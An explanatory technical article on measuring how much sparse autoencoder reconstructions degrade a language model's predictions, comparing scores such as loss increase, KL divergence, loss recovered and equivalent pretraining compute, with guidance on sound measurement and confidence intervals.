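# Expressing the loss of a language model run through a sparse autoencoder as equivalent pretraining compute

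## Running a language model on reconstructed activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Between receiving its input and making a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that converts each list into a few active features and then rebuilds the list from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside language models, use these features as a readable substitute for the activations. The rebuilt list is never exact. Researchers can test how much the error matters by replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones, running the rest of the language model, and measuring how much worse its predictions get.

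The resulting loss is a small number in an unfamiliar unit, so some researchers convert it into the amount of pretraining compute that would produce a model with the same loss. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that when OpenAI's GPT-4 ran on their largest autoencoder's reconstructions, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

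### Next-token prediction and its loss

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's weights over a huge body of text to raise the probability of the token that came next.

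The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. Take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take minus its natural logarithm, and average over all $T$ tokens of the test text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 nats; at a probability of 0.05, it is about 3.00 nats. Lower is better, but even an ideal predictor would not reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. A difference between two losses corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so when the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls by a little under 10%.

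A language model's loss depends on the text it is measured on and on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so the losses of two models are safe to compare only when both models predict the same tokens of the same text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warn in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the constants in their own fits depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and so have no fundamental meaning.

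### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process every token position in parallel. At each position the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that vocabulary entry. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds the result of its computation back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

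The residual stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones. Attention layers also use information from other token positions, but they read it from the residual streams at those positions. If the residual stream at layer 12 is replaced at every position, layer 13 and everything after it therefore receive only the replacement. The residual stream at each position is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

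### The sparse autoencoder

The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation is that models represent more features than they have neurons, with each feature as a direction in activation space and only a few features present at once. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions.

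The language model whose activations the autoencoder reconstructs is the subject model. Let $x$ be one activation vector from it, with $d$ entries. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the activation and multiplies the result by an $n \times d$ matrix, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. This gives one score for each of the autoencoder's $n$ dictionary entries, called latents. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Researchers often call latents "features", but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reserves that word for the concepts that the subject model supposedly represents, since a latent may or may not match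 one. Each latent corresponds to one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column by the latent's score, sums the results, and adds the offset back.

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the reconstruction error small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

This objective does not include the subject model's predictions, so it penalizes an error that has no effect on the later layers' computation as much as an equally large error that severely disrupts it.

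GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 numbers. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, train autoencoders with four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, which is 3,072 for this model, and let 64 of them be active on each token. The decoder must rebuild the 768 numbers from the values and indices of those 64 latents. Because the code is sparse, the reconstruction loses some information. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents, $k$, approaches the dimension of the stream, $d$, but the code is then no longer sparse, so there is little reason to use it.

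Other designs let the number of active latents vary from token to token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a Google release for the Gemma 3 models, includes JumpReLU autoencoders, which set every score below a learned threshold to zero. The usual measure of sparsity is therefore L0, the average number of latents active on a token. For a TopK autoencoder, L0 is $k$.

### Splicing the reconstruction into the forward pass

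A forward pass is one run of a model from input tokens to output probabilities. Splicing interrupts it at a single point:

1. Feed a test text to the subject model and run it up to the chosen layer.
2. Take the activation vector $x$ at each token position and encode it, which leaves a few active latents.
3. Decode those latents into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
4. Put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$ and discard the original.
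5. Run the remaining layers as usual, up to the next-token probabilities.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss of those probabilities on the text.

The subject model's weights stay as they were. Nobody retrains the upper layers to cope with the slightly wrong vectors that now reach them.

The rest of the calculation uses three quantities, obtained from two runs of the subject model over the same text. The clean loss is the model's loss with its original activations, and the spliced-in loss is its loss with the reconstructions in their place. The loss increase is the spliced-in loss minus the clean loss, and would be zero for a perfect autoencoder. Delisle and Tan call this difference "splice cost", Lieberum and colleagues call it "delta LM loss", and Gao and colleagues call it "delta cross-entropy".

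Delisle and Tan measured it for nine open models, using 64 active latents at the middle layer and Wikipedia text. Six of their results follow, with the spliced-in loss calculated here by adding the two numbers they report.

| Subject model | Clean loss (nats per token) | Loss increase | Spliced-in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.112 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.298 |
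| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 3.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 3.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 2.814 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 2.625 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the typical probability of the correct token drops from about 6.6% to 6.0%. Clean losses can be compared within the Pythia family but not across model families, because different families use different tokenizers. The same number of test sequences gave 17,571 predictions for the Pythia models and 18,097 for Gemma.

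The reconstruction error would not have predicted these numbers. The Qwen autoencoders leave only 0.04% of the activations' variance unexplained and the Gemma-2-2B ones leave 4.7%, over a hundred times as much, yet Qwen's loss increases more. Delisle and Tan trace this to a few enormous activation values that dominate the variance, so an autoencoder that reconstructs those values well leaves little variance unexplained even if it reconstructs the rest badly. Splicing avoids this problem by passing the reconstructed activations through the subject model's upper layers, so errors count by how much they affect the loss.

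The loss increase also depends on where the reconstruction is spliced in. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders on three sites in each layer of Gemma 2 and found consistently higher loss increases at the residual stream than at the outputs of single attention or MLP sublayers (the two components of a transformer layer), although the share of variance left unexplained was roughly the same. They conjecture that one sublayer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in the input to later layers. Loss increases at an MLP output and at the residual stream are therefore not directly comparable, even in the same subject model.

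### Training compute, and reading a loss as compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, in floating-point operations or FLOPs. (The term here means a count, not a speed.) A good estimate needs only two numbers. For each token, a forward pass performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about twice that. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly count $6N$ operations per training token, and a run over $D$ tokens costs

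$$C \approx 6ND.$$

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues calculated 5.76 × 10²³ with a more detailed count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

Compute is a useful yardstick because loss depends on it predictably. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI fitted a curve to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code outside the training set. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models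 with Momentum* (2026) estimates that the points on OpenAI's plot span about ten orders of magnitude.

The regularity depends on the compute being used well. Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. A curve of loss against compute therefore applies to a particular way of dividing compute between model size and data.

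Given such a recipe, loss always falls as compute increases, so each loss on the curve corresponds to exactly one amount of compute. Forecasters use the curve to predict loss from compute, but one can also use it to find the compute for a given loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does this with a formula fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' models. For a spliced model, the given loss is the spliced-in loss.

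The Pythia rows of the table allow a rough version of this by hand. On reconstructions, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of an untouched Pythia-1.4B. All the Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so by the $6ND$ rule the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute to train as the larger. With this autoencoder inserted, Pythia-6.9B therefore predicts Wikipedia text about as well as a model with a fifth of its training compute, or slightly less. This estimate uses two models rather than a fitted curve, and the autoencoder is small, so the fifth is only an illustration. It still shows that a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in equivalent compute, since the loss rose by 8% and the equivalent compute fell by about 80%.

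### Three quantities that share the word "compute"

Papers on sparse autoencoders use "compute" for three different things, sometimes within a few pages of each other.

Autoencoder training compute is the compute used to fit the encoder and decoder. The opening figure of Gao and colleagues' paper plots reconstruction error against this quantity. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute to train more than 400 autoencoders for the main Gemma Scope release. In its announcement of the release, Google DeepMind (2024) reported this as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the subject models. Unlike the 10% for GPT-4, this 15% does not measure how well the subject model runs on the reconstructions.

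The denominator is the subject model's pretraining compute, which was fixed before any autoencoder was trained on the model. OpenAI declined to disclose the absolute figure for GPT-4, but it drew its loss curve on an axis where GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers can still find a ratio such as 10%.

Equivalent compute is the hypothetical amount of pretraining compute at which the curve of loss against compute reaches the spliced-in loss. Dividing it by the subject model's pretraining compute gives the equivalent compute fraction, such as the 10% for GPT-4. Equivalent compute does not measure the compute needed to run the model, since a spliced forward pass still goes through every layer of the subject model and adds the autoencoder's own arithmetic. If researchers train an autoencoder for longer and its reconstructions do less damage to the predictions, the equivalent compute fraction rises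 towards 1, even though the subject model's pretraining compute is unchanged and only the autoencoder's training compute has increased.

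## Choosing a score for the damage

Splicing gives two losses for the same text, and researchers convert them into a score in several ways. The same autoencoder can look nearly perfect on one score and badly flawed on another. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page of test results, covers a Gemma Scope autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active per token. The clean loss is 2.94 nats per token, the spliced-in loss is 3.05, and the loss with the activations set to zero is 12.44. The scores below are calculated from these losses and a KL divergence from the same page. $L_c$ is the clean loss, $L_s$ is the spliced-in loss, and $L_0$ and $L_m$ are the losses when zeros or the mean activation replace the original activations.

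| Score | Formula | This autoencoder | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | $L_s - L_c$ | 0.11 nats | How much worse are the predictions? |
| Relative increase | $(L_s - L_c)/L_c$ | 3.7% | How big is the damage next to the loss the model already had? |
| KL divergence | average of $\ln(p/q)$, weighted by $p$ | 0.10 nats | How far did the predictions move, in any direction? |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | $(L_0 - L_s)/(L_0 - L_c)$ | 98.8% | How much better is the reconstruction than zeros? |
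| Loss recovered, mean ablation | $(L_m - L_s)/(L_m - L_c)$ | needs $L_m$ | How much better is it than one constant vector? |
| Equivalent compute fraction | $C(L_s)/C$ | needs a reference curve | What share of the training compute buys this loss? |

In the last row, $C$ is the subject model's training compute, and $C(L_s)$ is the equivalent compute on a reference curve of loss against training compute.

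### Absolute and relative increases

Computing the loss increase requires only the two runs. For the Gemma autoencoder, the increase is 0.11 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 10%. Gao and colleagues rightly object that a raw loss figure is hard to interpret in absolute terms. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so a reduction of 0.11 nats may take a small part of a weak model's training but most of a strong model's.

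Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, divide the loss increase by the clean loss. For TopK autoencoders with 50 active latents on Pythia-1.4B, they report increases of 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% at layers 12, 16 and 20. This ratio doesn't depend on how finely a tokenizer splits the text, because the number of tokens cancels. But the clean loss is an odd thing to divide by, because much of it comes from the unpredictability of the text. The same damage in nats therefore gives a larger percentage on more predictable text. A small percentage can also correspond to a large drop in equivalent compute, as it did for Pythia-6.9B.

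### KL divergence from the original predictions

Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the spliced model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence at one position is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The score is the average over positions. It is a close relative of the loss increase, which averages the same logarithm, $\ln(p/q)$, but only for the token that came next in the text. The KL divergence covers every token and weights each by the probability that the original model gave it. If those probabilities matched the true frequencies of the text, the two scores would agree on average, and for the Gemma autoencoder they nearly do, at 0.10 and 0.11 nats.

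When a reconstruction improves the model's predictions, the loss increase is negative but the KL divergence is still positive. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on a new autoencoder design, reports such a case at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma 7B, where one autoencoder lowered the loss from 2.543 to 2.397. The researchers found that the text they used differed from Gemma's pretraining data, and that replacing the real activation with the mean also lowered the loss. *Prisma* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for vision models, found layers of the image model CLIP where reconstructions reduce the loss, and suggests that the autoencoder may be removing noise.

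This favours KL divergence for interpretability, because a researcher who wants to understand a model wants its mistakes reproduced too. A reconstruction that corrects them is unfaithful even though it improves the loss. KL divergence also serves as a training target. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains autoencoders on it directly, and McDougall and colleagues add it to the reconstruction error when they fine-tune a few of the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders. The 2024 paper also describes a problem with every score based on outputs, which is that the spliced model may reach the same predictions through different computations in the later layers. To address this, the paper adds a training term that keeps the activations of those layers close to the originals.

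KL divergence and reconstruction error can also rank two methods in opposite orders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares two sparse replacements for an MLP sublayer of Gemma 3 4B. One is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to compute the sublayer's output from its input. The other uses the sublayer's own neurons, prunes most of them on each token and passes the result through a trained linear map. This second replacement had lower KL divergence than the transcoder, even though its reconstruction error was substantially higher.

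The usual scaling laws relate compute to loss, not to KL divergence, so the reference curve can convert only the loss into equivalent compute.

### Loss recovered, and why zeros make it look good

Loss recovered places the spliced-in loss on a scale between two reference points. The clean loss scores 100%, and the loss after some destructive replacement scores 0%. The usual replacement is zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero. With a loss increase of 0.105 nats and a gap of 8.9 nats between the zero-ablated loss and the clean loss, the score is

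$$1 - \frac{0.105}{8.9} \approx 98.8\%.$$

Twice the damage would still score 97.6%.

The problem with the fraction of loss recovered is its baseline, a model whose residual stream has been zeroed. Zeroing the stream leaves the later layers with no information about the input. The zero-ablated Gemma 2 2B has a loss of 12.44 nats, about the same as the 12.45 nats it would get by spreading its probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. In Gemma 7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured 30.36 nats after zeroing the stream at layer 13, which is far worse than uniform guessing. Almost any autoencoder scores well against such a baseline. One of theirs at layer 6 used only 2.2 latents per token on average and still recovered 95.6% of the loss, even though it raised the loss by 0.61 nats, enough to cut the typical probability of the correct token by 45%.

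Using zero ablation as the baseline also raises an autoencoder's score because of its learned offset. With all its latents off, an autoencoder still returns a constant vector, and a sensible constant can be much better than zeros. At the MLP output of layer 6, an autoencoder with an L0 of 0.2, inactive on most tokens, recovered 42%. At the troublesome attention output of layer 27, two autoencoders whose L0 rounds to 0.0 scored about 121%.

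Mean ablation removes this free credit by replacing each activation with the average activation. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines loss recovered this way, so a score of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than the mean vector. The mean is the constant with the smallest squared error, which makes it the natural baseline for a network that minimises squared error. Mean ablation usually does less damage than zero ablation because it keeps whatever all the activations have in common and gives the later layers roughly the kind of input they usually get. This shrinks the gap in the denominator and lowers the score. If the gap shrank from 8.9 nats to 4, the autoencoder in the example would drop from 98.8% to 97.4%, which most readers would still take as near-perfect.

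Mean ablation, unlike zero ablation, requires choosing which activations to average. *SharedSAE* uses the mean over a dataset, while *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses the mean of a batch, so two papers can both report "mean ablation" but have different baselines. The percentage is also meaningless where mean ablation lowers the loss, as it did at layer 27 of Gemma 7B, because the denominator is then negative.

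### The exchange of April 2024

Equivalent compute entered this discussion through a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their paper on 25 April 2024. Leo Gao, who was working on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, asked why zero ablation should be the relevant baseline. In Gao's own experiments, zero ablation completely destroyed the loss, so a score of 90% might mean little. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure while explaining only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. Gao proposed the "equivalent compute efficiency hit" as a more natural score.

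The Pythia losses from the previous section suggest that this offhand guess was about right. Uniform guessing over Pythia's vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. With that as a stand-in for zero ablation, Pythia-160M recovers 87% of the loss of Pythia-6.9B, which has about 40 times as many parameters, and Pythia-70M recovers 80%. A worse baseline, like the one at layer 13 of Gemma 7B, would raise both figures.

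Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that zero ablation was "pretty sketchy" and preferred mean ablation, especially on the residual stream. He thought a compute score would be nice, but that getting the scaling laws precise enough was a pain. He added that the choice did not matter for their paper, which compared two kinds of autoencoder, because loss recovered was probably the loss increase scaled by a constant, and the two were at least correlated.

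Arthur Conmy, another co-author, did not defend zero ablation as a great baseline either. They had used it for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and because a mean baseline takes more explaining. The updated paper would print all the losses so that readers could rescale them as they wished. But Conmy had three objections to the compute score:

- It is very expensive to compute.
- Nobody can calculate it from the autoencoder alone, because it requires facts about smaller language models.
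- It transfers poorly between sites, since splicing at an attention layer hardly affects the loss and splicing at the residual stream affects it most.

Conmy expected it to be "a useful expensive alternative to loss recovered, not a replacement".

Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model series already include them. Gao added that any score based on reconstruction has the problem with transfer, because different parts of a model hold different amounts of important information. Conmy then edited the comment to withdraw the point about transfer, because one could always rescale the compute figure into a "compute efficiency recovered", just as loss recovered rescales the loss.

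Gao was more convincing about transfer, although the rescaling would make little difference on the residual stream. A zero-ablated stream predicts about as badly as an untrained model, or worse, so its equivalent compute is close to zero and there is almost nothing to subtract. The reply about cost holds for a laboratory that has trained a series of models with one recipe. It is weaker for an outside researcher if the model being studied has no smaller versions, or if those versions were trained differently. Nobody in the thread answered Nanda's worry about precision, which is the most serious objection because a small error in loss can become a large error in compute.

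Gao and colleagues published their paper that June. They reported the compute score in the main text and put the zero-ablation score for the same GPT-4 autoencoder, 98.2%, in a footnote.

### When the choice changes a conclusion

Nanda's point about rankings is correct for most of these scores. If the subject model, site and test text are fixed, the clean and ablated losses are constants, so the relative increase and loss recovered are linear functions of the spliced-in loss. Equivalent compute is a nonlinear function of it, but a lower loss always means more compute because the reference curve always falls. These scores therefore rank autoencoders in the same order. KL divergence can rank them differently, because two autoencoders with the same spliced-in loss can have different KL divergences.

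*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports both the loss increase and loss recovered, so the two can be compared. Its method replaces the fixed activation function of an existing autoencoder with a trainable one and fine-tunes the result. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the four autoencoders in the main comparison have loss increases of 0.142, 0.114, 0.101 and 0.096 nats, and their loss recovered is 98.6%, 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.0%. Both measures rank the autoencoders in the same order, except that the last two tie on loss recovered because of rounding. Reducing the loss increase from 0.142 to 0.101 nats removes 29% of the damage but raises loss recovered by 0.4 percentage points. On Gemma 2 2B, reducing the loss increase from 0.031 to 0.016 nats removes about half the damage and raises loss recovered from 99.7% to 99.8%.

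Scores that rank autoencoders identically can still give different impressions of the tradeoff between damage and sparsity. At layer 20 of Gemma 7B's residual stream, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a gated autoencoder with 28 active latents that recovers 98.5% of the loss, and another with 123 that recovers 99.6%. The denser autoencoder uses more than four times as many active latents to recover about one percentage point more of the loss, but in nats it does 72% less damage (0.071 against 0.251). No score determines how much sparsity that improvement is worth, but a researcher who looks only at the percentages will probably undervalue it.

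Comparing or averaging loss recovered across sites is even more misleading, because the baseline differs between sites. At layer 13 of the same model, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss by only 0.045 nats, while zeroing the residual stream raises it by 27.8. A loss increase of 0.01 nats therefore lowers the score by 22 points at the MLP output and by 0.04 points at the residual stream. An average over several sites mostly reflects the sites where ablation does the least harm.

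### What papers report now

Zero-ablation loss recovered is still common, two years after the Gated paper conceded that the zero-ablation baseline was weak. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses it, and *ProtSAE* (2025) applies it to protein language models. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) has it as one of three headline measures. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) pairs it with a KL score, which is one minus the KL divergence of the spliced model divided by that of the zero-ablated model. The KL score has the same weak baseline. Neuronpedia's Gemma autoencoder gets 99% on it, with a KL divergence of 0.10 for the spliced model and 10.06 for the zero-ablated one.

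Other recent papers give the damage in nats. Delisle and Tan do so, and *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports the degradation in cross-entropy next to a normalised reconstruction error. Yin and colleagues give both the loss increase and loss recovered. The papers above also use mean ablation, relative increase and unscaled KL divergence, but none of these papers from 2025 and 2026 uses equivalent compute as its score.

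Conmy's remedy of printing every loss adds one line to a table and lets readers choose which score to use. From the clean, spliced-in and ablated losses, they can calculate the loss increase, the relative increase and loss recovered, and can look up the equivalent compute if a reference curve exists. They can't do this from a percentage alone. A loss recovered of 99.0% corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.1 nats if the gap between the clean and ablated losses is 10 nats, and about 0.28 nats if the gap is 28. On a reference curve, those increases correspond to very different amounts of compute.

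## Measuring the spliced-in loss

A small error in loss can become a large error in compute. The measurement therefore has to use the same conditions as the reference curve and be precise enough to detect a small difference between two much larger losses.

### The test text

The test text should come from the same distribution as the text used to measure the reference curve's losses, and be tokenized the same way. The choice of text affects the autoencoder as well as the subject model. Lieberum and colleagues spliced Gemma Scope autoencoders into Gemma 2 and measured the increase in loss on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The increase was smallest on generated mathematics problems, possibly because they are formulaic, and largest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. The researchers suspect the autoencoders did badly on Europarl because they were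 trained mostly on English text.

The text should also be held out from the training of both networks. An autoencoder may reconstruct activations it trained on unusually well. If the subject model has seen the text but the smaller models on the reference curve have not, its clean loss will be too low for its compute. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) hold out 10% of a web-text sample for evaluation and train their autoencoders on the rest.

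That guarantees a match with the autoencoder's training text, but the reference curve may use different text. For instance, Yin and colleagues train autoencoders for Pythia-160M on the Pile and evaluate them on OpenWebText, so their loss increases include any effect of the change of text. For a compute figure, the loss should be measured on the reference curve's text, because a loss on other text can't be compared with the curve.

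### Context length

Language models predict later tokens in a sequence better because they have more preceding text to use. A short test window leaves out those easier positions, which raises the clean loss. Suppose a model averages 4 nats over the first 64 positions and 3 nats over the next 960. Its clean loss is 4.00 in 64-token windows and 3.06 in 1,024-token windows.

The autoencoder has the opposite trend. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and they suggest that the residual stream holds more features there. Lieberum and colleagues saw the same in Gemma 2 9B, where the reconstruction error climbed quickly over the first few tokens and then levelled off. Their loss increases by position were too noisy for a firm conclusion but looked slightly lower at the start. If the loss increase in the example is 0.05 nats on the first 64 positions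 and 0.10 afterwards, the short window gives 0.05 and the long one 0.097. A short context can therefore make the model look worse and the autoencoder look better. (Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts in all their experiments, GPT-4 included.)

Windows longer than the autoencoder's training sequences cause a different problem. One public set of GPT-2 small autoencoders, trained on 128-token sequences, works well up to about that length. Beyond it, the reconstruction error and the added loss rise steeply, especially in the early layers. Autoencoders for Pythia-70M, also trained on sequences of up to 128 tokens, show no such rise. This is probably because GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the residual stream at each position, and its autoencoders weren't trained on the vectors for positions past 128, whereas Pythia encodes position inside its attention layers.

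It is safest to measure the spliced-in loss at the context length used for the reference curve, provided the autoencoder was trained on sequences at least that long. If it wasn't, rerunning the reference models on shorter windows is better than comparing losses from two different context lengths.

### The first position

The first token of a sequence needs its own rule. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the norm of the residual stream is more than ten times as large at the first position as at other positions. Earlier research had linked these large activations to attention heads, which use them as a default target when nothing else in the text is relevant.

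The autoencoder reconstructs first positions very well by the usual measure, which divides the error by the size of the activations. But in the layers with these large norms, splicing damages the prediction at the first position much more than at others. If an activation is ten times as long as an ordinary one, its squared length is a hundred times as large, so a squared error of 1% equals the entire squared length of an ordinary activation. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that the large component serves later tokens, and that the model may subtract it near the end, when it computes the next-token prediction. The reconstruction error would then be large compared with the small remainder that matters for that prediction.

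Researchers can handle the position in three ways, which give different numbers:

- They can splice in the reconstruction and count the resulting loss.
- They can splice it in but leave the position out of the average. Its error can still reach later tokens through attention.
- They can keep the original activation there, which protects the later tokens too.

Lieberum and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both exclude special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, from their averages. The recipe that Yin and colleagues follow for Pythia and Gemma also drops the first token of every training context. An autoencoder trained this way is never trained on first-position activations, which is a good reason to keep the original activation at that position. Whichever positions are excluded, the clean loss and the losses on the reference curve should be averaged over the same positions.

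### Putting the reconstruction back

Many autoencoders receive a rescaled activation. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of the vector's entries and then scale the vector to length 1. If $\mu$ is that mean, $s$ the length after subtraction and $\hat{u}$ the autoencoder's output, the vector to put back is

$$\hat{x} = s\,\hat{u} + \mu\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Without this step the later layers would receive a vector of the wrong length. Since $\mu$ and $s$ come from the original activation, two exact numbers per token bypass the latents, which helps the autoencoder a little.

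Conventions differ even between autoencoders in one paper, and code that gets them wrong will usually still run. When training on Pythia and Gemma, Yin and colleagues divide all activations by a single constant, the root-mean-square length over the dataset, so the output needs multiplying by that constant unless the weights already account for it. Their ReLU and TopK autoencoders from SAEBench, a public benchmark, subtract the decoder's offset before encoding, but the JumpReLU ones do not. Of their two public autoencoders for "layer 6" of GPT-2 small, one reads the stream before the layer and the other after it.

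A simple check is to replace the autoencoder with a function that returns its input unchanged, leaving the rest of the code, including the rescaling, as it is. The spliced-in loss should then equal the clean loss up to rounding. Gao and colleagues define their loss increase relative to the loss with a perfect autoencoder, which is what this run measures. This is a null test, a measurement under a condition known to have no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one for the same purpose by comparing two samples from the same model.

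Code still passes this test if it never makes the replacement, splices at the wrong layer, or uses the wrong offset convention. Splicing in zeros reveals a missing replacement, because zeroing the residual stream should raise the loss to about the level of uniform guessing or worse. Comparing the measured L0 and reconstruction error with the published values catches most of the other errors.

### Clean and spliced runs on the same tokens

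The average loss on a sample of text depends heavily on which passages it contains. A passage full of unfamiliar names has a high loss with or without the autoencoder, so running both versions of the model on the same tokens and subtracting their losses passage by passage cancels most of this variation.

Let $a_j$ be the clean loss on sequence $j$, $b_j$ the spliced-in loss on it, and $J$ the number of sequences. The variance of the estimated loss increase is

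$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{b}-\bar{a}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{J}.$$

The covariance term is zero when the two losses are measured on separate samples of text. Suppose the original and spliced losses each have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats between sequences, their correlation on the same sequences is 0.99, and each is measured on 2,000 sequences. The standard error of the difference is 0.016 nats with separate samples and 0.0016 nats with paired measurements. For a loss increase of 0.10 nats, pairing narrows the 95% interval from 0.07–0.13 to 0.097–0.103. Separate samples would need a hundred times as much text to reach the same precision.

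Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing even for unrelated models, because they tend to do poorly on the same questions. A clean and a spliced run share all their weights and differ only in the vectors at one layer, so their losses should correlate much more strongly.

### A confidence interval for the loss increase

The calculation needs one number per sequence, $d_j = b_j - a_j$. With sequences of equal length, the loss increase is the mean $\bar{d}$, and its standard error is

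$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(d_j-\bar{d})^2}.$$

The 95% confidence interval is $\bar{d} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$.

Using single tokens as the units would make the interval too narrow, because tokens from the same passage are not independent. Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. Averaging within sequences first gives almost exactly Miller's clustered formula. If one long document fills several windows, the document is the better unit. Documents differ in how repetitive they are. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's estimator remains correct in that case, while a mixed-effects model with one shared variance is only an approximation.

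A pilot run gives an estimate of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the $d_j$, and an interval of $\pm h$ then requires about $(1.96\,\sigma/h)^2$ sequences. In the example above, $\sigma$ is 0.07 nats, so an interval of $\pm 0.01$ nats requires about 190 sequences and $\pm 0.003$ nats about 2,100.

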